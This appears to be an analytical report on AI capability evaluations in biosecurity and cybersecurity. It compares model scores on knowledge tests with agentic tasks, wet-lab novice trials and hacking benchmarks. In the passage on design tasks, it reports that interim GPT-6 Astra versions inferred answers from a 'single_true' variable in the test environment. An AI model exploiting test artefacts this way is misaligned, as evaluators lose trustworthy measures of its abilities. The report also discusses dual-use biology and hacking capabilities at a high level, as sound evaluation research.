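*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer tasks that combine biology with programming. In fragment design, the agent must divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a commercial supplier can make and that will join up correctly. In robot programming, it writes code for a liquid-handling robot, which measures and mixes small volumes of liquid, to carry out a standard DNA assembly. The third task concerns the screening of DNA orders, and Liu and colleagues withheld its prompt for safety reasons. A program scores each result from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

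The experts had at least two years of Python programming experience and either a doctorate in a field such as molecular or computational biology or equivalent industry experience. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 per task and were not allowed to use AI. Together they spent 175 hours on the three tasks. Each average includes scores from nine to 13 experts. Every model attempted each task ten times, and its score excludes attempts it refused.

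| | Fragment design | DNA-order screening | Robot programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert average | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (52% refused) | 90% refused | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (50% refused) | All refused | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (58% refused) | All refused | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (28% refused) | All refused | 0.73 (10% refused) |
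| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 (1% refused) | 0.44 (1% refused) | 0.73 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, but on fragment design the median expert must have scored close to zero. In their rankings of the models against the 12 experts on that task, a score of 0.75 beat seven experts, a score of 0.76 beat 11, and a perfect score also beat only 11. Four experts therefore scored about 0.75 and one scored 1.00. Those five scores add up to about 4, which divided by 12 gives the reported expert average of 0.33, so the other seven experts must have added almost nothing to the total.

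By the same calculation, seven of 13 experts scored near zero on the screening task. The median expert had therefore essentially failed both tasks, and any agent that produced something usable would have beaten that expert. It is fairer to compare the models with the experts who succeeded. On fragment design, those five experts averaged 0.80, and the models ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. This supports the claim that agents matched competent experts, which is still a notable result, but not that they far outperformed them.

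Programming seems to account for many of the failures. Liu and colleagues corrected simple syntax errors before scoring, but some experts also made mistakes in their programs' logic. A biologist would normally design fragments with dedicated software or by hand, not by writing a script. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a SecureBio publication by the team behind the benchmark, says people fell behind most consistently in coding. It suggests that the screening task may be the most relevant of the three to biosecurity, because it depends more on biological creativity and the experts were most competitive there.

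The experts and the agents also worked under somewhat different conditions. The experts used an earlier version of the instructions with more hints about the biology. The robot set-up changed slightly between the two versions, and the agents received a copy of a laboratory manual that their web tool could not fetch. Some of these differences favour the experts and others favour the agents, so they don't bias the comparison in an obvious direction.

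Scores on ABC-Bench don't rise steadily from one model generation to the next. Claude Sonnet 4 outscored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on fragment design, and Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.4 on robot programming. Refusals may explain the first result, because when a model declines half its attempts, few are left to score and those may be unrepresentative. GPT-5.4 refused only 10% of the robot programming attempts, too few to explain the second result.

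The oldest models in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025 and already beat the expert averages on fragment design and robot programming. Models had therefore passed experts on those tasks by May 2025, at most 16 months after they passed the UK institute's experts on open biology questions in early 2024. For the institute's plasmid task, the gap was at least 19 months.

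Both tasks involve designing DNA on a computer, but the plasmid task leaves more of the work to the agent. The fragment task provides the target sequence in a file, while the plasmid task requires the agent to decide which sequences it needs, find them and put them in order. The longer lead on the plasmid task fits the earlier arithmetic on long chains of steps, but two tests from different evaluators can't establish that the number of steps caused it.

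When the virology test came out in April 2025, the best models already beat expert virologists, so that crossing also has only a latest possible date. That date is within a month of the latest possible date for ABC-Bench, so nobody can tell from these two tests whether answering practical virology questions came before or after designing DNA fragments.

The same team checked whether the robot code worked outside a simulator. In June 2025 it gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit, the locations of the reagents and webcam photographs of the robot's deck. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the code. When the code failed to compile, a human assistant passed back the error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem in one attempt. The assistant made no other changes to the script.

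All three runs correctly assembled the kit's harmless control DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing. Three successes are only weak evidence of reliability, because a method with a 37% success rate would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. The physical runs went better than the simulated ones. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the model didn't always check its own work in the simulator, while in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors until the script ran.

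That loop supplied part of the error recovery that an agent needs, and a person still prepared the robot and carried the product through to sequencing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can write working instructions for one routine procedure, but it is not evidence that a model can run a laboratory. It is still closer to physical work than any question set.

### ProtocolQA, where the order reverses

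One troubleshooting test does not fit the pattern of scores rising on questions before they rise on tasks. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, so models must explain in their own words how to fix a flawed protocol. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience set the baseline.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports that all the models it compared scored below both the 54% "consensus" expert baseline and the median expert's 42%. The 43.8% sometimes quoted for GPT-5.3-Codex contradicts this, because it would put the model above the median expert. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI now describes the 54% mark as the 80th-percentile expert's score. With only 108 questions, a score in this range has a standard error of nearly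 five points, so Astra's score is indistinguishable from the median expert's and probably below those of the better experts.

Agents had beaten the expert averages on fragment design and robot programming by May 2025, but no OpenAI model had reached the expert level of 54% on open-ended ProtocolQA by September 2026. If lead time is measured between these two thresholds, it is negative, with question-answering at least 16 months behind task performance.

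However, both sides of that comparison are weak. The ABC-Bench averages include many experts who scored near zero, and ProtocolQA may be a poor measure of what models know about failed experiments. OpenAI runs another open-ended test, TroubleshootingBench, with 156 questions on 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories. The protocols are not available online, and their authors had to change several steps in any that came from a publication. Astra scored 48.44%, compared with 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile.

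ProtocolQA is the test on which models trail the experts, although it uses well-known published procedures that the models have probably seen in training. Memorisation would produce the opposite result. ProtocolQA differs even more from the UK institute's open-ended troubleshooting questions, on which models passed the average expert in mid-2024. The two tests supposedly measure the same skill, but the dates they give for models passing experts are more than two years apart.

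Some of the difference may come from grading. Each ProtocolQA item contains a planted error, so a sensible fix for a different plausible fault could receive no credit. The experts were graded by the same rule, but the best of them still outscored the models. Faulty questions could also explain why ProtocolQA scores have plateaued near 42% while scores on other biology tests keep rising. Only an audit of the questions could show which explanation is right.

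The reversal shows that agents can do some practical biology before models reach expert level on questions about it. An evaluator who used open-ended ProtocolQA as the early signal would have received no warning before agents could write working code for a laboratory robot. Because ProtocolQA doesn't test hazardous knowledge, the reversal doesn't show that agents can carry out dangerous tasks before models have the relevant dangerous knowledge.

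### The newest models

SecureBio tested two OpenAI models before release and reported both their knowledge scores and their agentic results. It tested a version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and later published results for that model's successor in the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI turned off its biology content filters for both assessments.

| Knowledge test | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol |
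|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 60% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 68% |

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test follows the virology test's design but covers standard laboratory methods. World Class Bio has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on a test about work with high-concern human pathogens. It outscored every human expert on all four tests, except for one person who answered only two World Class Bio questions. Experts often answered only part of a test, so these rankings compare a model's average over all the questions with a person's result on a few.

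Scores on the virology test have barely risen, from 52.0% for GPT-5.5 to about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI, not SecureBio, reported the last figure. World Class Bio scores rose 15 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not all of that is a gain between model generations. SecureBio puts the improvement at about nine points, which implies that it used a higher GPT-5.5 score than the one from the April test version. Either way, GPT-5.6 Sol improved much more on World Class Bio than on the virology test, although both test advanced biology.

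The agentic results for GPT-5.5 were strong but less conclusive. On ABC-Bench, it matched or exceeded GPT-5.4 on every task but set no records. SecureBio's reviewers found its biological reasoning strong and some of its mistakes trivial, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. A model can evidently lose marks on an agentic biology task through errors unrelated to biology, which a knowledge test would not detect.

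SecureBio also ran ABLE, a set of nine tasks that follow a protein-design project from planning to choosing the best candidates. The agent has to use specialised biological AI tools such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. The model also sometimes produced a refusal and then continued the task, so the attempts can't be cleanly sorted into refused and completed.

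When SecureBio evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it added ReproBAIT, a test in which an agent reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and tries to rebuild the tool. The model's rebuilt tools reached on average 82% of the originals' published performance, which matched or slightly exceeded the result of every other model tested. The model also achieved the best results so far on every ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning. The version prepared for release refused the task about DNA-order screening outright, while a version without trained refusals achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that task.

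The refusals make agentic crossing dates harder to establish with each generation. Evaluators who can test only the released version of a model may record no success on a sensitive task that the underlying model can do. Versions without trained refusals solve this problem, but outside evaluators depend on developers to provide them.

Some design tasks remain beyond the newest models even without refusals. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and a version trained not to refuse four tasks that involve predicting laboratory results on proteins and viruses. On three of them, a higher score is better:

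| Prediction task | Best Astra score | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of a viral shell used to deliver genes | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of small changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of coronavirus proteins into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The fourth task concerns the evolution of a virus that infects bacteria. Its score measures error, and the best result, 12.58, missed the mark of 9.40 or lower. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529 on the first task and 0.43 on the third, so there was almost no progress on either.

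Counting again from early 2024, biology knowledge has led performance on these tasks by at least 30 months, and the gap is still growing. But the passing thresholds are preliminary. OpenAI chose them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it reports no human scores on the tasks. The tasks also require predictions that specialists might not be able to make, so a model could fail all four and still be a capable laboratory assistant.

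Flaws in a test can also cause low scores on design tasks. OpenAI has just retired a test in which the model receives five candidate proteins and has to pick the one that binds to a target. Random guessing would score 20%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored 0%, probably because the instructions didn't specify that exactly one protein was correct. Some interim versions of Astra inferred this from a variable in the test environment that had "single_true" in its name.

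## Trials in which people do the laboratory work

Apart from three DNA assemblies run by a robot, the biology results described so far come from models that answered questions or worked on a computer. Laboratory work also requires a person to keep cells free of contamination, judge by eye whether they are healthy, and get through a procedure lasting several days without spoiling it. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from hands-on mentorship and not from reading. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) points to the small decisions and fixes that never reach a paper's methods section. So even a perfect troubleshooting score does not show whether a beginner with a model's help could do the work. Wet-lab trials can test this, but they are rare, and most have been very small or very short.

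### The 2025 trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions. A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use a model.

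The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was added in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

Five tasks used low-risk materials and together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants measured tiny volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive over several generations, joined pieces of DNA into plasmids, produced a virus that cannot replicate by itself, and measured an amount of RNA. Staff told them the goal of each task but gave them no protocol. They chose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

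Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
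|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of the model group succeeded, against 63% of the other group. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group was ahead on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, but not to have helped more people finish.

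Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

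### What a trial of this size can exclude

On the core sequence, the model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

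The absolute numbers are more informative. Experts and professional-grade forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. If the true rate with models were 27%, about 21 of the 77 people should have finished, and a result as low as four would almost never occur. The usual formula for a difference between two proportions puts the largest plausible gain at about six percentage points. The trial therefore contradicts the forecast of how many beginners would succeed with models, but not the forecast that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which lies inside the interval for that ratio.

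Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have completed both. Instead, four people in one group and five in the other completed the whole sequence. The average result for novices may therefore be a poor guide to what the most able ones can do, and they matter most for misuse.

The same models scored very well on questions. According to a post by one of the trial's co-authors, published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Active Site chose the models partly for such scores. If the threshold for execution is a detectable gain in beginners' completion of the core tasks, models had not reached it by August 2025, at least 17 months after they passed the UK institute's experts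 on open biology questions. This 17-month minimum is less certain than the one for plasmid design, because a trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling could easily have missed a real effect.

### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

Models help beginners much more with written work than with laboratory work. In the UK AI Security Institute's protocol-writing study, people with models had 4.7 times the odds of success of people without them. In Active Site's laboratory study, the largest advantage on any task was about 1.8 times the odds, for cell culture. The two studies used different people and tasks, but the gap is wide and is what one would expect if good instructions remove only one of several obstacles.

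The institute also states that in its internal studies novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The first claim is compatible with Active Site's result, since some novices succeeded there too, including five who had no model. The risk depends on how many more novices succeed with a model than without one, but the institute published no numbers for its claims. The link with heavier use is hard to interpret because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in cell culture and didn't find it.

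The largest effect comes from a trial done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no science background and alternated over two months between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and each typically did one coding or agentic task under one of the two conditions. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four test sets that allowed a comparison.

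Six of the eight sets are still question answering, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, and the other two are agentic. The multiplier also starts from a low base. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them, so the assisted novices still got most of the problems wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper behind one long virology task, which probably reduced the advantage of having a model.

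The models in this trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were from the same generation as Active Site's, so newer technology can't explain why the gain was fourfold on a computer but an uncertain 1.4-fold in the laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers that models may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is reasonable, although the two trials also had different participants, tasks and scoring.

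Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outscored novices using them. Some novices evidently asked poor questions or overrode correct answers. A test of the model alone therefore overstates how much it helps a novice, even before any laboratory work begins.

### How much of the failure was in the hands

Participants' records suggest that the low completion rates were due partly to wrong advice and not only to clumsy bench work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND from November 2026. They concentrated on cloning. Before mixing anything, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list, which is purely a computer problem.

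Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the 77 people as requesting the correct fragments. Many of those 56 had in fact requested several fragments, with the correct ones among them, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. After recoding, the numbers look like this:

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Joined the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the correct fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
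| Also used a suitable assembly method | 29 |
| Produced both correct plasmids | 12 |

The new coding raises the success rate on the hands-on part, among people with the right materials, from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because those who chose the wrong fragments might have failed the hands-on part anyway. People who choose correctly are probably more careful in other ways too. Even so, just over half of those who requested materials (31 of 60) made their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked.

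This matches what Hong and colleagues saw in the conversations. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The model group submitted its first material requests sooner, but they were correct about as often as the internet group's. So part of the gap between o3's virology score and the laboratory result was not due to participants' manual skill. The models could answer an expert's well-framed question and still fail to help a beginner who described a practical problem badly.

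The cell culture result also weakens the strongest version of the argument that lab work depends on tacit skill. People traditionally learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without one. The internet group's success rates fell furthest below the team's pilot estimates in cloning (18%, against an assumed 58.5%) and virus production (12%, against 42%).

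Video may have replaced some of the mentoring. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. By the end, the model group trusted its models less than it had in the second week, while the internet group increasingly believed that models would have helped. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, which fits the popularity of the videos. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites LabOS, a system that connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots to assist with laboratory work in real time. It also cites Brent and McKelvey, who argued in 2025 that existing models could guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. It acknowledges that none of the work it cites demonstrates the whole path to a weapon. Accurate guidance was also not enough for most of Active Site's participants,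 since 17 of the 29 who had a sound plan for cloning still failed.

### Models released since the trial

Nobody appears to have published a completed wet-lab trial of novices with 2026 models. Such trials are slow to organise. According to METR, Active Site's trial took a dedicated team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR recommends running two such trials a year to check the question-based tests that developers use for each release.

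Reflection, the developer of the Beam model, says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. The trial it has reported was a planning exercise in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, an open model, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain. Fewer of the Beam group's plans scored above zero, and its best plan scored lower than the Kimi K3 group's best. The sample was small, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The exercise also had no internet-only group, so it can't show how much either model helped.

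The evidence on newer models is still indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. The researchers think a repeat of the trial could show a larger benefit. That seems likely for cloning, where wrong advice ruined many attempts.

Deciding what to do next remains hard for the newest models, though. In *LabBench*, which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real points at which a laboratory had to choose its next experiment. Biologists checked the tasks, and the agents earned marks for matching 20 to 22 features of the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right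 next one. One-sentence hints showed that they already had the relevant knowledge.

The clearest sign of a gap between knowing and doing in the 2026 models is that they have the knowledge but fail to apply it unprompted. But this result comes from a company preprint with one attempt per task, and an agent could lose marks for proposing a sensible experiment that the laboratory did not choose. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks because most earlier tests use images and charts selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results.

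Models have done better as assistants to professionals. In 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved a laboratory protocol for cloning, with people carrying out the experiments. This shows that a model can contribute useful ideas to experiments carried out by skilled people, but not whether it can make up for a lack of skill.

In a later project, robots did most of the handwork. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. Over six months and six rounds, the model designed more than 36,000 protein-making experiments, and the robots ran them. The cost of one protein fell to $422 per gram, from the $698 that another team had reported. People chose the goal and set the limits. The biggest improvement came in a round when they gave the model internet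 access and analysis tools but also supplied better DNA and cell extract, so the model's share of the gain is unknown. The effect is smaller in ordinary laboratories. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Whether the trials understate or overstate the risk

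Active Site's result may be too reassuring. The models are now more than a year old, and the participants were beginners at using them. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong in a dish of cells. METR adds that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. An attacker could also practise for longer than 156 hours, and might not be a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers.

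The trial does not support the idea that more practice with the models would have been enough. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and neither did those who uploaded more images. This evidence is limited because the volunteers chose how they used the models and the comparison covers only one task.

The trial may also make the work look too easy, for equally concrete reasons. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and every necessary material, while an attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. Participants did the steps as separate tasks and never had to join them into one project. The cloning was simpler than most real cloning, and a sequencing service returned results within a day. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original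 target, because participants had received only small volumes of plasmid. The virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Participants also had access to models without safety classifiers, though this may have been only a small advantage, since nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite safeguards.

An equipped laboratory and easier tasks raise the success rate in both groups, so the 5% and 7% overestimate what a novice could do alone. These conditions don't necessarily inflate the benefit of having a model, however. The trial left out finding suppliers and planning a whole project, and if models are especially good at helping with those stages, it missed some of the benefit. The use of old models and inexperienced users does directly affect the difference between the groups. The trial is therefore better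 evidence that few novices could have made a virus in 2025 than that models will continue to make little difference.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from models, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely. Their estimates of the risk moved much closer together after they saw the original trial's result and one another's forecasts.

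## Repeated testing in cyber, 2023 to 2026

In cybersecurity, there is much better data on how well models carry out tasks than on what they know. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on hacking tasks since late 2023, but the question sets in its trends report cover only biology and chemistry. The longest published series of scores for hazardous cyber knowledge uses WMDP and has large gaps.

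### Scores on WMDP's cyber questions

When Li and colleagues released WMDP in early 2024, models did far worse on its cyber questions than on its biology ones. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored 43% and 46% on cyber but 66% and 76% on biology. GPT-4, which the team included as an upper bound, scored 51.8% on cyber and 81.6% on biology. After the correction for guessing, GPT-4's scores were little more than a third on cyber and about three quarters on biology.

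GPT-4 had textbook knowledge of the field, scoring 84.5% on the computer security questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions. But in the first version of WMDP, 1,090 of the 2,225 cyber questions required the model to examine assembly code (the low-level instructions that a processor runs), a program function or captured network traffic. Li and colleagues recorded whichever of the four answer letters the model rated most likely, so it could not work through the code before answering.

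xAI later published WMDP scores alongside results on Cybench, the set of 40 professional-level CTFs, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The company removed its safeguards for these tests and counted only Cybench challenges that the model solved without guidance.

| Model | Date of publication | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | Cybench |
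|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Early 2024 | 65.5% | 42.9% | – |
| Yi-34B | Early 2024 | 76.3% | 45.8% | – |
| GPT-4 | Early 2024 | 81.6% | 51.8% | – |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 87% | 79% | 43% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 85.2% | 81.4% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 87% | 84% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91% | 91% | 53% |

Cyber knowledge scores started far below biology scores and caught up. The gap was 30 points for GPT-4, eight for Grok 4 and zero for Grok 4.20.

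Part of the rise from 52% to 79% probably comes from how Grok 4 answers questions. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, and that should help a lot with questions about code. The same skill helps with hacking challenges. A rise in WMDP's cyber score is therefore weaker evidence of new knowledge than a rise in its biology score.

WMDP's cyber questions also lack an expert baseline. The Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 model cards list human scores of 61% for the biology questions and 43% for the chemistry questions, but none for cyber. Without a baseline, nobody can say when models passed human experts, and any crossing date depends on an arbitrary threshold.

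### Whether knowledge reached its ceiling first

In cyber, knowledge scores did not rise before AI systems could carry out tasks. In early 2024, GPT-4 had yet to learn the answers to most of WMDP's cyber questions, while the best models had already begun to solve some of the UK institute's easier hacking tasks. Over the next two years, the WMDP cyber score rose from 52% to 84%, and success on the institute's apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% to 50%. Knowledge scores neared their ceiling only in 2026, when execution scores were also high.

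In the Grok series, the lead depends almost entirely on the mark chosen for knowledge. Grok 4 had passed 75% on the cyber questions by August 2025, and Grok 4.20 was the first Grok model to solve half of Cybench, in April 2026. By publication dates, that is a lead of at least seven months. If the knowledge mark is raised to 90%, there is no measurable lead, because Grok 4.20 was the first to pass both marks.

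WMDP scores are also more precise than Cybench scores. The standard error is about one percentage point for a WMDP score, which is based on about 2,000 questions, and about eight points for a Cybench score near 50%, which is based on 40 challenges. The five-point rise in WMDP score from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 is therefore probably real, while the four-point fall on Cybench could easily be due to chance.

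Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, ability rose by about 1.0 unit on the knowledge questions and 0.4 on Cybench, if all items have a slope of 1 and the knowledge scores are corrected for guessing. This suggests that knowledge grew faster, but the uncertainty on the Cybench figure is about 0.45 units. Grok 4 Fast doesn't belong in this trend because it is a cheaper, faster variant of Grok 4, not its successor.

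The series then stops. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from July 2026, gives WMDP scores for biology (90.9%) and chemistry (87.3%) but not for cyber, and uses a newer benchmark, CyberGym, to measure hacking. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists CyberGym and another newer benchmark, CVE-Bench, among its cyber tests, but not Cybench. At 91%, the old questions left little room to measure further progress, and faulty questions may account for some of the remaining nine points.

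### Cybench scores and the conditions behind them

Cybench results from other evaluators are hard to combine into a single trend because each evaluator changed something about the test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers four open models from 2025 and counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. Even with ten attempts, Llama 4 Maverick solved only seven of the 40 challenges (17.5%), and the best of the four, gpt-oss-120b, solved 11 (27.5%). Their single-attempt success rates must have been the same or lower.

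*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) used 35 of the challenges and allowed one attempt at each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 46%. xAI had reported a similar score, 43%, for Grok 4 two months earlier, although the two evaluators used different software and slightly different sets of tasks.

None of these figures is a reliable record of the best possible score at the time. xAI says that Grok 4.20, which scored 53%, did not exceed the frontier. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by the last quarter of 2025 the company considered such benchmarks "totally saturated".

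In the same quarter, xAI reported 39% on Cybench. Both statements can be true, because Armadin used additional training and human expertise, while xAI ran its model with standard tools. Slater's company sells attack testing, so he has a commercial reason to call the public tests inadequate, and Axios gives no scores to check his claim against. But if he is even roughly right, the date on which AI solved most of Cybench could differ by half a year or more depending on who ran the tests.

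The tests that replaced Cybench ask models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) collected the best published scores in August 2026:

| Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, one attempt | 93% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| CyberGym | 83.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitBench | About 70% | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 |
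| ExploitGym, six hours | 35% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 25% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

CVE-Bench and CyberGym both came out in 2025, so models approached the top of these execution tests in well under two years. They took about as long on WMDP's cyber questions, from early 2024 to early 2026. In biology, by contrast, the best models still fail some design tasks long after scores on the question sets neared their maximum. ExploitGym is the only test in the table on which models still score far below the maximum, and results depend on the time allowed, with four extra hours raising the score from 25% to 35%.

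The only published scores on these four tests come from a few developers of the strongest models. The table therefore covers only two models and can't show when any of these scores passed a particular level.

### The UK institute's difficulty levels

AISI's own suite covers a longer period, because a single evaluator ran it on successive models. The institute sorts its self-contained hacking tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten years.

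| Date | Apprentice tasks | Expert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Under 9% | None |
| Early 2024 | Just over 10% | None |
| Late 2025 | 50% | First successes |
| April 2026 | Over 85% | 73% |

All figures up to late 2025 come from the December 2025 trends report, and the April 2026 figures come from AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports the apprentice-level result and says that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 scored in a similar range. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025.

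The success rate on expert tasks rose from 0% to 73% in about a year, while the rate on apprentice tasks had taken two years to rise from 9% to 50%. Item response theory predicts this pattern when ability rises quickly and each level has a fairly steep slope.

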